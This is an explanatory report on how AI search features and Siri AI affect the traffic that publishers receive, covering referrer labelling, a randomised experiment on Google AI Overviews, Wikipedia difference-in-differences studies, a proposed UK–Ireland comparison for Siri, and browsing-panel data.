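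Publishers had no good way to count visits from Google's AI features on their own. A click in an AI Overview carries the same referrer as a click on an ordinary Google result, so a site's traffic software can't tell them apart. Most clicks in AI Mode carry no referrer. For AI Overviews, publishers had to wait until Google published the clicks in December. If Siri's links carry no label, publishers will likewise depend on Apple for click counts.

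In mid-October 2026, a fault in ChatGPT reportedly left links in the text of its answers with neither a referrer nor a tag. Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)* (2026) found that the ChatGPT visits it could identify fell by 57 per cent between 9 and 15 October. Clickport sells traffic software and has an interest in the problem, but there is no reason to think that more than half of those readers had stopped visiting. A publisher looking only at its "ChatGPT" line might have concluded that they had. Similarly, a traffic report with no line for Siri is poor evidence that Siri sends no readers.

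Analytics software also has to recognise the label on a visit. Google Analytics has had a separate channel for AI assistants since May 2026, but Clickport found that visits from Perplexity still went into the general referral category. ChatGPT visits that carry only the tag can end up under "Unassigned". Even if Siri passes a referrer, publishers might not find its visits where they first look.

A website owner with a suitable iPhone can test how Siri labels the visits it sends. The owner asks Siri a question so specific that it cites the site, taps the link, and checks the server log to see whether the referrer field for that visit is filled or empty. The test is worth repeating in Spotlight on a Mac, because SearchPilot found that several assistants behave differently on phones and computers. A few taps would be enough to establish the labelling for that version of Siri, but they wouldn't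 show how many other people tap the links.

Apple's new software may also add automated visits to publishers' traffic figures. Safari's Notify Me feature checks a page for a price drop or a restocked product and alerts the user. In June, Search Engine Journal reported that Apple had not explained how these checks would identify themselves to websites. If they look like ordinary visits, a shop or review site could see its direct traffic rise while fewer people read its pages.

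### Five people who get the same answer

Suppose five people ask Siri what to do with a toddler in Lisbon when it rains. They all get the same answer, which names the travel blog and links to its page on the subject.

| Person | What they do next | What the blog's traffic software records |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reads the answer and puts the phone away | Nothing |
| Boris | Taps the link, and the referrer arrives | One referral from Siri, if the software recognises the label |
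| Carmen | Taps the link, but no referrer arrives | One direct visit to the toddler page |
| David | Types the blog's address that evening | One direct visit to the homepage |
| Emma | Searches Google for the blog's name the next day and clicks | One visit from Google Search |

Siri's answer led to four visits, but the blog's software attributes at most one of them to Siri. It attributes Emma's visit to Google, though she would never have searched for the blog if Siri hadn't named it. The table includes both Boris and Carmen only to show what happens with and without a referrer. If Siri's links never carry one, Boris's visit also counts as direct, and the blog's records show no visits from Siri.

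Few people type the full address of an inner page, so the owner can infer that Carmen, whose visit was recorded as direct, probably followed a link. That link could just as easily have been in a WhatsApp message or an email as in Siri's answer. If Siri had linked to the homepage, as it did for the Boston news, her visit would look exactly like David's.

Lara suggests tracking direct visits and searches for a site's name as possible signs that assistants are mentioning it. The blog could record both for a few months and look for a rise. Any rise would include David and Emma, but also people who heard about the blog from a friend or saw it in a newspaper.

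Ana is the person publishers worry about most, and the blog has no record of her. She may be a lost reader, or she may never have opened a travel blog anyway. Suppose all five people would have searched Google without Siri. If two of them would have opened the blog, Siri has doubled its visits from two to four. If all five would have opened it, Siri has reduced its visits from five to four. The blog's records would be the same in both cases, even if Apple reported every impression and tap. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing people who get AI answers with similar people who don't.

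## A randomised experiment on AI summaries in Google Search

No such comparison exists for Siri AI, but Agarwal and Sen (2026) made one for Google Search. For their paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, they hid Google's AI Overviews from randomly chosen people for two weeks and counted clicks through to websites. People made about 40 per cent fewer clicks when Google showed an overview than when the researchers hid it. Rijo cited this experiment on the day Apple released Siri AI.

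### How the experiment worked

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use a desktop computer for more than filling in surveys, with Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 entered the experiment, according to PPC Land. The researchers removed 19 people whose job was rating search results for Google, because they were unlikely to search like ordinary users.

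Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded what they searched for, what Google showed them and what they clicked. Software randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google's normal results, with an overview whenever Google produced one. For another 374, the extension removed the overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

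In the group without overviews, the extension still recorded when Google would have shown one, so the researchers could compare the same sort of search in both groups. In a survey at the end, more than 95 per cent of the people in the control and hidden-overview groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) published their plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, before the results came in. It listed the outcomes they would measure, including clicks and time spent on the pages people opened, which makes it harder to try many measures and report only the striking ones. They recruited fewer than the 1,500 participants they had hoped for, but had estimated that about 125 in each group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks. The shortfall therefore matters little for the main result, though it makes results for small subgroups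 less certain.

### Why random assignment matters

Most earlier studies compared searches that had an overview with searches that didn't, or compared traffic before and after Google introduced the feature. The first method can mislead because the two groups of searches differ in other ways. For example, someone who types the name of a shop usually wants its website and will click the link regardless of what else is on the page, and Google seldom shows an overview for such a search. Searches with overviews could therefore have fewer clicks even if the overviews had no effect. The second method can mislead because people may have started using ChatGPT in the same months. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, tried to avoid this second problem by comparing Wikipedia's traffic across languages.

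The experiment randomly assigned people to see overviews or not. Two large random groups will be much alike in age, habits and curiosity, and in ways nobody thought to measure. Their clicks will still differ somewhat by luck, but statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. If the actual difference is much larger, the overviews almost certainly caused it.

Two checks support this reading. On searches for which Google produced no overview, the extension had nothing to hide, and the groups clicked at almost the same rate, 0.63 clicks per search in the control group and 0.66 in the other. After two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups for the roughly 60 per cent of participants who kept the extension. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks fell among people who began to see overviews and rose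 among those who stopped seeing them.

The cruder method would have given a similar result here. People in the control group made 0.38 clicks per search with an overview and 0.63 per search without one, a gap of 40 per cent. But researchers had to hide the overviews to learn that they accounted for nearly all of the gap.

### How many clicks the overviews cost

The researchers released their results in April 2026 and revised them in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revised percentages. The clicks reported are organic clicks, meaning clicks on unpaid links to other websites.

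| | April version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Searches analysed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that trigger an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Clicks per such search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per such search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks due to the overview | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
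| Rise in zero-click searches due to the overview | 33% | 34.5% |

The control group and the hidden-overview group each had the same number of people in both versions, so the revision seems to have removed about 2,000 searches but no people. The changes are too small to affect any conclusion, but the June figures are the ones to quote.

Showing an overview cuts clicks by 39.8 per cent, but hiding it raises them by about two-thirds, because the same 0.25 clicks are a larger share of 0.37 than of 0.62. The marketing article *Google’s bounce clicks defence just collapsed under a test* confuses the two percentages in the April figures, reporting that clicks "rose 38%" when the researchers removed overviews. The actual rise was about 60 per cent. If websites now get 370 visits from 1,000 searches with overviews, a publisher who made the same mistake with the June figure would expect 517 visits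 without them, but the experiment suggests about 620.

The 39.8 per cent figure also applies only to searches with an overview, which make up about four in ten. Across all searches in the April data, people made an average of 0.52 clicks per search with overviews and 0.64 without, so websites lost about a fifth of their clicks from Google.

Clicks on ads didn't change measurably, but they were so rare, at about 0.02 per search, that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The number of searches didn't change measurably either. People without overviews made about five fewer searches in two weeks than the control group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17. Google says that overviews lead people to search more, and a modest increase would fit these numbers. It would not have made up for the lost clicks, because people without overviews still made an average of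 7.6 more clicks each on the affected searches over the two weeks than the control group, and that total already reflects any change in how often they searched.

The overview reduced clicks when it appeared above all the other results, as it usually did. People then made 0.32 clicks per search, against 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google decides where the overview goes, so differences in the kind of question may explain part of this contrast. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12 when an overview appeared above it.

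The results also varied by type of search. Hiding an overview added 0.26 clicks on informational searches, in which people want to learn something. These searches, which the Lisbon blog depends on, made up 71 per cent of the total. The researchers found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or trying to buy something, but they had far fewer such searches to work with.

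### The AI Mode group

In the June version, people whom the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.53 in the control group. The 0.36 isn't directly comparable with the 0.37 for searches with an overview. It covers every search, including those for a particular website, while the 0.37 leaves out the majority of searches, which have no overview and on which people click more.

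The AI Mode result is also less reliable because many people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that adds "udm=14" to the address of each Google search, which brings back a plain list of links. Agarwal and Sen counted both as dropouts and treated the comparison as exploratory. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they don't stay similar if the most annoyed people leave one of them.

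Those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google about 2.9 out of 5, compared with about 4 in the other groups. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably left by then, so the full group's rating would presumably have been even lower. The effect on clicks is harder to judge. If the people who left were those keenest to visit websites, 0.36 is too low for the full group. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search and included all the clicks made during it, which raises the figure.

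A second experiment gives similar results. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) summarises a study of 1,100 people by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, published in August. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to a website by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's April data. Giving people only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points, nearly twice the drop that Agarwal and Sen found, and again lowered satisfaction. It also led more people to try other search engines.

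### Were the lost clicks worth having?

Google argues that the lost clicks were worth little. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, published in August 2025, it claimed that total clicks had stayed fairly stable while average click quality had risen, defining quality clicks as those "where users don't quickly click back". Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has since spoken of "bounce clicks", and told PPC Land that overviews replace visits by people who only wanted to skim a headline. She said someone planning to spend ten minutes on a long article would still open it.

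Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for a search in which someone finds what they need on the results page and leaves. For example, if someone wants to know when the sun sets in Lisbon, opening a travel blog does little for them, or for the blog beyond letting it show an advertisement.

In the satisfaction survey, people without overviews were just as satisfied with Google, found information just as easily and thought the information was just as good. Many critics of Google have taken this as a refutation of its claim that overviews spare people pointless clicks. *Google's bounce clicks defence just collapsed under a test* argues that if the claim were true, removing overviews should have made people less satisfied.

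The survey could have missed small gains in convenience, as Agarwal acknowledged to Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. The participants saw about 40 overviews each in two weeks. If each overview saved ten seconds (an invented figure), the total saving was less than seven minutes, and few people would remember that when asked to rate Google on a five-point scale. The survey did detect the dislike of AI Mode, but AI Mode was a much bigger change. The survey is good evidence against the idea that overviews make search noticeably better, but it didn't measure how much the lost visits were worth to publishers.

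People's behaviour after clicking is a better test of whether overviews mostly remove shallow visits. If they do, the group without overviews should have made more of those visits, and its average visit should look worse. The June version reports that in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to Google's results, and about 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds without any further action. Time spent on the website didn't differ measurably either.

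A rough calculation suggests that the extra visits people make when overviews are hidden were less than twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds. Hiding overviews adds 0.25 clicks to the 0.37 that people make anyway. If all the extra visits had ended that quickly, along with 18 per cent of the others, 51 per cent of visits in the group without overviews would have been that short. If the extra visits had been twice as likely as the others to end that quickly, the share would have been about 25 per cent. Search Engine Journal's figure of roughly 18 per cent is well below both. The calculation assumes that the clicks people make despite an overview are much like the ones they would have made without it. A slight difference in quality could still have escaped notice.

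The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that the lost clicks were mostly worthless, at least by measures close to Google's definition. It doesn't show whether they were worth less money, because the researchers couldn't see purchases. Sen also told Seufert that Google might be measuring something else, perhaps in types of search that this sample is too small to examine. Google could answer the question with its own data, but Search Engine Journal notes that the company hasn't released any to support the claim about bounce clicks.

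### What carries over to Siri

The experiment shows that people who get an answer from Google often don't open a website they would otherwise have opened. This is probably also true when the answer comes from Apple. But the 39.8 per cent figure may not apply to Siri AI, because it depends on the design of Google's page in early 2026, and Siri AI differs from that page in several ways.

The most important difference is that Siri has no list of ordinary results under its answer. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that links inside the overviews brought only about 7 per cent of the clicks on those searches in the experiment, while Agarwal and Sen give about 8 per cent in their own article on the results. Either figure works out to about 0.03 clicks per overview. Nearly all the other clicks went to links elsewhere on the page, which Siri doesn't offer. The rate may be even lower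 outside the experiment, since *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in only about 1 per cent of visits to overviews.

These rates could underestimate how often Siri users tap source links. Someone who wants to read more after a Google overview can scroll down to the usual results, while a Siri user has only the source links. People in the AI Mode group, who didn't have the usual list, did click links in the AI answer. But the extension sent them to AI Mode even when they just wanted to reach a particular website, which a Siri user can do directly in the browser.

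The experiment also didn't cover phones, where much of Siri's use takes place. Radsch expects overviews to reduce clicks to websites even more on phones. That is plausible, since an overview takes up more of a small screen and pushes the other results further down, but it is still a guess. Spoken Siri answers differ even more from the Google searches in the experiment. Somebody who hears an answer through AirPods while walking may never see a link. Without Siri, they might have waited until they got home to search, or forgotten the question.

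Everyone in the experiment was already searching Google, so every click they didn't make was one a website could have had. Siri also gets questions that nobody would have typed into a search engine, and answering those doesn't take visits away from websites. The participants also didn't choose whether to see an overview. People who choose to ask Siri may be the ones who want only a short answer, and they might have clicked less than average on Google as well.

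### A formula for Siri's effect on visits

These differences can be put into a simple formula:

**change in visits = (questions asked of Siri × clicks per Siri answer) − (questions moved from search × clicks per search)**

The first part is the number of visits that Siri's links bring, across all questions put to Siri. The second is the number of visits that search would have brought from the questions people would otherwise have asked a search engine.

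Suppose people ask Siri 1,000 questions, 600 of which would otherwise have gone to Google, and each Siri answer brings 0.05 clicks on average. These three numbers are invented, but the clicks per Google search come from the experiment's June figures.

| What Google would have shown | Visits from Siri | Visits lost from search | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overview (0.37 clicks per search) | 50 | 222 | −172 |
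| No overview (0.62 clicks per search) | 50 | 372 | −322 |

The loss is smaller when Google would have shown an overview, because the overview would already have prevented many of the clicks. If Google would have shown one for half of the 600 questions, websites would lose 247 visits. Comparing Siri with the search results of a few years ago therefore exaggerates how much traffic publishers lose because of Siri itself.

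Two rates from the experiment can replace the invented 0.05. With the 0.03 from links inside overviews, Siri's answers would bring 30 visits, and websites would lose 192 visits overall if Google would have shown an overview and 342 if it wouldn't. With the 0.36 from the AI Mode group, websites would gain 138 visits in the first case and lose 12 in the second. The 0.36 rate is probably much too high for Siri, but it shows that the formula can give a gain.

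The number of questions that move from search matters just as much. At 0.05 clicks per answer, Siri would add visits if fewer than about 135 of the 1,000 questions came from searches with overviews. For searches without overviews, the limit is about 80. PPC Land reports that wider access to ChatGPT's search feature cut traditional searches by 9.4 per cent, but that is a share of the searches people used to make. The formula uses the share of Siri's questions that came from search. Apple could count the questions, but it would have to run an experiment or ask users to find out what they would have done without Siri.

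The loss could be smaller than the formula suggests. The formula uses average clicks per search, but the questions people take to Siri may be quick ones that rarely led to a click. It also leaves out people like David and Emma, who remember the Lisbon blog's name from Siri's answer and visit it later without tapping a link.

The result is a total for all websites, and a single publisher can do much better or worse. If the Lisbon blog is Google's first result for rainy days with a toddler, it could lose many visits when parents ask Siri instead. If it is on the third page, it gets almost no visits from that search, so even an occasional tap on a link in Siri would be a gain.

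## Comparisons across languages and countries

Randomised experiments like Agarwal and Sen's are rare because researchers have to recruit hundreds of people and control what their browsers show them. But technology companies often release a feature in one country months before another, so researchers can compare the change in a place that got the feature with the change over the same months in a place that didn't. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

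Suppose an AI search feature arrives in country A but not in country B. A website's daily visits from A then fall from 1,000 to 850, and its visits from B fall from 500 to 450. Country A lost 15 per cent, but B lost 10 per cent without the feature, perhaps because summer had started or because people everywhere were using chatbots more. Without the feature, A would probably have lost 10 per cent too and ended up at 900. The feature therefore seems to have cost 50 visits, or 5.6 per cent of 900. As a formula:

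**effect = (A after ÷ A before) ÷ (B after ÷ B before) − 1**

Simply subtracting one percentage from the other gives −5 points, which is close enough when the changes are small.

The method assumes that, without the feature, visits from A, which has it, and B, which doesn't, would have changed by the same percentage. Statisticians call this parallel trends. A can send twice as many visits as B, or have younger or more curious people, as long as those differences stay the same. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because nobody can see what would have happened in A without the feature, so researchers usually check whether visits from A and B changed by similar percentages before it launched.

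### AI Overviews and Wikipedia

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, two researchers at the University of Washington used this method to study Google's AI Overviews. Google added overviews to ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024 and in other countries over the following months, but only reached the European Union in early 2025. For the rest of 2024, people in the United States therefore saw overviews by default, while people in Germany and France did not.

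Wikipedia publishes monthly figures for how many readers reached each article from an outside search engine. The figures include the article's language but not the reader's country, so the researchers used language as a stand-in for country. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while about 77 per cent of traffic to the German and French editions comes from Germany and France respectively.

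The researchers compared each English article with the German or French article on the same subject, from December 2023 to December 2024. They had 499,927 pairs with German and 530,873 with French. Both articles in a pair needed at least ten search visits in each of the five months before the launch, because Wikipedia doesn't publish smaller counts. When a count later dropped below ten, they entered ten for an English article and zero for a German or French one. That makes any loss in English look smaller, though other ways of filling in the missing counts hardly changed the results.

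| Average monthly search visits per article | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, paired with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, paired with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Putting these averages into the formula gives a fall of 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French. The researchers get the same figures from a statistical model of percentage changes, and they calculate a loss of about 100 million visits a month. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but they calculate that a site with ads would lose between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from a drop of that size.

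German Wikipedia articles lost more than a tenth of their search visits even though Germany had no overviews. Comparing only English Wikipedia's visits before and after the launch would have suggested that overviews caused a fall nearly three times as large as the researchers' estimate.

### Did the languages really move together?

Before May 2024, search traffic to the English articles moved closely with traffic to the German and French ones. The researchers tested the assumption more formally, then repeated the tests on a comparison with Japanese articles. That comparison ends in July 2024 because Google brought overviews to Japan that August.

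The Japanese comparison showed no steady drift between the two languages before the launch. Extending the small drift there was into the following months reduced the average monthly effect only from about 15 per cent to a little over 14. In another test, the result held as long as any drift after the launch that was unrelated to overviews was no more than half as large as the biggest one before it. That is reassuring but not a very demanding standard, because a drift as large as the earlier ones would hardly be surprising.

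The size of the Japanese estimate is more troubling. English search traffic fell by 16.5 per cent relative to Japanese, about three times as much as relative to German or French. The shorter period may explain some of this, and school holidays could explain more of it. American schools and universities have mostly closed by mid-June, while Japanese pupils have lessons until late July. If students often use Wikipedia for homework, English traffic would fall relative to Japanese in those months even without overviews.

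Tests on the months from December to April can't detect a difference between summers. The researchers would need data from the summer of 2023, but their data start too late. German and French holidays are more like American ones, so the estimates of about 5 per cent are more believable. But the choice of language can evidently change the estimate by far more than the statistical margin of error.

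### Where the figure of 15 per cent came from

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) still cites a much larger effect of approximately 15 per cent. That figure comes from an earlier version of the same Wikipedia paper, which used different data and a different calculation.

The earlier version counted all page views, including those that didn't come from search. It followed 52,262 popular articles from October 2023 to August 2024 and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It treated 22 March 2024, when Google began testing overviews, as their start date.

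The calculation probably made the biggest difference. The earlier version subtracted numbers of views, whereas the current one compares percentages. English articles averaged about 1,458 views a day before the change, and articles in the other languages about 144. If summer had cut views by 10 per cent in every language, an English article would have lost 146 views a day and the others 14. The earlier method would have counted the difference of about 131 views, or 9 per cent of the English total, as a loss caused by overviews, even if overviews had no effect.

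Something like this seems to have happened. English articles lost about 242 views a day, and allowing for the other languages reduced that only to 221, which is the 15 per cent fall. As a check, the researchers ran the percentage model on the same data and found a fall of 3.5 per cent. A different percentage model gave 8.1 per cent. The earlier version's results by topic, which range from a fall of about 20 per cent for culture to 7 per cent for science and technology, come from the same kind of subtraction and need the same caution.

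The 15 per cent figure is therefore out of date, even though it is close to the newer Japanese estimate. That estimate uses a better method but probably a worse comparison language.

### How 5 per cent and 40 per cent can both be right

Agarwal and Sen found that an overview cut clicks by 39.8 per cent, about eight times the effect on Wikipedia. But they measured only searches that produced an overview, while the Wikipedia figures cover everyone who reached an English article from any search engine, and most of those people never saw an overview.

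A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, and Google has about 90 per cent of the search market. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 41 per cent of searches produced an overview. If an overview cuts clicks by 39.8 per cent, the expected fall in Wikipedia's search traffic is:

0.40 × 0.90 × 0.41 × 0.398 = 0.059, or 5.9 per cent

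This is close to the estimates from German and French, though partly by luck. The 41 per cent comes from early 2026, and Google shows overviews more often now than it did in 2024. The share also depends on what people type. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 per cent of them, but for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. Using 13.7 per cent in the calculation gives an expected fall of 2 per cent, and using 64.7 per cent gives 9 per cent. But some English readers outside the United States also saw overviews as Google expanded them during 2024, which would make the fall larger.

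Wikipedia may also be unusual. An overview can easily replace its short factual articles, but overviews also link to it more than to most sites. The researchers suggest that other publishers may lose more, and that Agarwal and Sen's volunteers may have been more active searchers than average. They also mention a study of Reddit, the discussion site, which found that comments increased after overviews appeared. Google's overviews often link to Reddit threads that would not rank near the top of the ordinary results.

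The effect of overviews on a publisher's traffic therefore depends on how many of its readers see them, and a publisher cannot assume that its traffic will fall by 40 per cent or by only 5 per cent.

### Measuring Siri with British and Irish iPhones

Apple's dispute with the EU allows a similar comparison for Siri AI. iPhone users in the UK have had it since 14 September 2026, but those in Ireland still don't have it. Most people in both countries read in English, and many British websites have Irish readers.

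Both countries also got iOS 27, so changes that came with the new software in general should affect them equally. These include Apple's new AI features for editing photos and browsing the web, which EU users also get. But EU users lack some features related to Siri AI, including new writing tools and a Siri mode in the camera (Apple, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, 2026). The comparison would therefore measure the combined effect of Siri AI and these related features, not only the effect of world-knowledge answers.

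A publisher with readers in both countries could count its iPhone visits for eight weeks before the release and eight weeks after. It should count visits from every source, because its traffic software may not identify which ones came from Siri.

Here is the calculation with invented numbers. Each country's average before the release is set at 100, so the sizes of the two audiences don't affect the result.

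| iPhone visits | Before 14 September | After 14 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 100 | 94 | −6 |
| Ireland | 100 | 98 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of Siri AI | | | −4 |

The publisher's index of visits fell from 100 to 94 in Britain and from 100 to 98 in Ireland, which did not have Siri AI. The estimated effect of Siri AI is a loss of 4 points if the publisher subtracts the Irish fall from the British one, or 4.1 per cent if it divides 94 by 98.

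The publisher can check this result against visits from Macs. Siri AI works on Macs in the EU, although Notebookcheck noted in June that users had to set the system to English, which most Irish users presumably do anyway. Since Macs in both countries have the assistant, it should affect British and Irish Mac visits about equally. If British Mac visits fell by 1 point more than Irish ones, something else was probably reducing British traffic, and the publisher could lower its estimate for iPhones from 4 points to 3.

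Android phones may be an even better check, because they don't have Siri in either country and people use them much as they use iPhones. Mac users in the two countries might also adopt Siri at different rates, which would create a separate gap between them.

No published version of this comparison is known, although a large publisher could have made one privately. It requires only visitor records that separate countries and devices, and nothing from Apple.

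### What could spoil the comparison

Siri AI did not reach all British iPhones on 14 September. Vaculík (2026) reported in *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* that most iPhones were still running the previous system on 1 November. By 5 December, iOS 27 had reached 60.7 per cent, according to Vaculík's (2026) *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*. These figures come from a Czech website's own tracking, so the British and Irish shares may be different. Even people with iOS 27 may not use the assistant. In *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*, Engadget expected that users would have to switch it on themselves while it was in beta.

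If Siri AI does reduce visits, the gap between the two countries should therefore widen over several months. A change in how the publisher counts visitors might explain a sudden drop in mid-September better than Siri AI would. A comparison that stopped at the end of September would miss most of the effect.

Many phones also can't run Siri AI. TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* quotes an estimate by Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, that more than half of iPhones don't support Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features that Siri AI requires. If 45 per cent of a publisher's British iPhone readers had a suitable phone and 61 per cent of those had installed iOS 27, only about 27 per cent of its British iPhone readers could use the assistant. For total iPhone visits to fall by 4 per cent, visits from that group would have to fall by about 15 per cent.

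An effect of 4 points is therefore probably too much to expect in the first few months, and a smaller one would be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the gap between British and Irish visits normally varies by about 3 points from week to week. With eight weeks on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval around an estimate of −4 would run from about −7 to −1. The publisher would need about 72 weeks on each side to detect an effect of 1 point. Even 72 weeks would be enough only if each week's variation were independent of the last, which is optimistic because a big news story can last for a month.

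Several publishers could pool their records to reduce this variation, but pooling would not remove the effect of anything that affected the whole of the UK. A general election, for example, would draw British readers to every news site at once. The publishers could limit the comparison to pages that people in both countries read for the same reasons, such as recipes or phone reviews, and leave out politics and sport. They should also check the same weeks in 2025, in case British traffic changes every September in a way that Irish traffic doesn't.

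Google also complicates the comparison because it keeps changing its own AI answers, and not always everywhere on the same day. Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and the UK's competition authority are both looking into AI Overviews. If either made Google alter its results page, search traffic would change in one country and not the other. Visits from Android phones should show the same change, so the publisher could detect and subtract it.

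HomeView, Apple's screen for the home, could also distort the comparison. It went on sale in the United States in November, but MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) reports that it won't be available in the EU because Siri AI isn't on iPhones there. Where HomeView is sold, some people may ask it questions they would otherwise have looked up on their phones.

A second launch date would help to rule out coincidence. Siri AI began working in Spanish on 26 October, so a Spanish-language site could compare its iPhone readers in Mexico with those in Spain. If visits from the UK began to fall relative to those from its European neighbour after 14 September, and visits from Mexico relative to those from Spain after 26 October, a single unrelated event would be unlikely to explain both.

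Apple's eventual launch of Siri AI on EU iPhones would allow the same test in reverse. If Siri AI takes visits away from publishers, Irish traffic should start to fall relative to British traffic after the launch.

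## What traffic records and browsing panels show

Most figures on AI answers and publishers' traffic come from research firms, which log the browsing of volunteer panels, and from publishers, which count visits to their own sites. These records cover far more people and websites than Agarwal and Sen's experiment, and a few extend into autumn 2026, after Apple released Siri AI. But nobody assigned the AI answers at random, so a fall in clicks or visits may have other causes.

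### What people do after a Google search

The best-known panel study is now dated. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and in 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary 1 per cent of the time. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary (26 per cent) than after one without (16 per cent).

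Pew's researchers had the addresses of the pages people visited in March but couldn't see what was on their screens, so they ran the same searches again in April to see whether a summary appeared. Google may have shown a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse, so some searches are probably in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers also collected at most three sources from each summary, so the 1 per cent figure may leave out some clicks on other sources.

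A bigger difficulty is that the two groups contain different kinds of searches. Pew found summaries for 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8 per cent of one- or two-word searches, many of which are probably meant to find a particular website.

Suppose people run 800 short searches and ask 200 questions. They click a result in 16 per cent of the short searches and 4 per cent of the questions, whether or not a summary appears. These numbers are invented, but the shares of searches with a summary are Pew's.

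| | Short searches | Questions | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a summary | 64 | 120 | 15 | 8% |
| Without a summary | 736 | 80 | 121 | 15% |

Summaries have no effect in this example, yet the click rates are the same as Pew's. The real searches are unlikely to be so extreme, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that summaries caused most of the gap Pew found.

According to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), 68 per cent of American Google searches from January to April 2026 ended without a click, up from about 60.5 per cent in 2024. SparkToro, an audience research company, took the 2026 figure from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a large panel. That figure excludes searches in Google's phone app. The 2024 figure came from another firm's panel, so part of the rise may reflect the change of panel.

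SparkToro thinks AI Overviews, which it says appear on at least 20 per cent of searches, almost certainly drove the rise. The experiment is a rough check on this. On searches that produced an overview, showing it raised the zero-click share by 19 percentage points. If a fifth of all searches have an overview, that comes to about 4 points overall, or about half of the 7.5-point rise. If the share is 41 per cent, as in the experiment, overviews could explain all of it. AI Mode can't have contributed much, because only 0.34 per cent of searches reached it.

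A zero-click search can also be followed by another search that leads to a website. SparkToro doesn't count a second search as a click, and the share of searches that led to another search rose by 7.2 points, almost as much as the zero-click share. Someone who searches for museums in Lisbon, and then for ones that open on Mondays, may well click a result of the second search.

### Visits to the top million sites

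Similarweb also estimates websites' total visits from all sources. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, describes SparkToro's analysis of these estimates for the million most visited sites, published on 10 November. Estimated visits fell by 12.2 per cent between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026.

The first quarter of 2022 was the peak of the series, so almost any later quarter would look weak in comparison. The figures also cover only browser visits. If someone who used to read film reviews on websites now watches them in TikTok's app, the websites lose visits for a reason unrelated to AI.

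SparkToro also divided the visits by the number of people online and found a fall of 29.2 per cent per person. This figure is less reliable because it depends on DataReportal's count of internet users. Rijo points out that the count jumped in 2025 mainly because official figures for India and China were revised. Part of the fall per person therefore comes from better counting of people who were already online.

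### What publishers' own counts show

Publishers' traffic software counts actual visits rather than estimating them as a panel does. In the summer of 2025 Digital Content Next, an American trade association, asked its members about their visits from Google. *Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic* (Kint, 2025) reports a median fall of 10 per cent over eight weeks compared with a year earlier. The median fall was 7 per cent for news companies and 14 per cent for the others.

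Nineteen companies supplied figures (Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*), and the association has about 40 members, according to Digiday. Companies that had lost traffic had more reason to respond. Kint, who runs the association, also presents the figures as a case against Google. The figures may well be accurate, but they reflect everything that reduced search traffic in those eight weeks, which could include a change in Google's ranking or a slow month for news.

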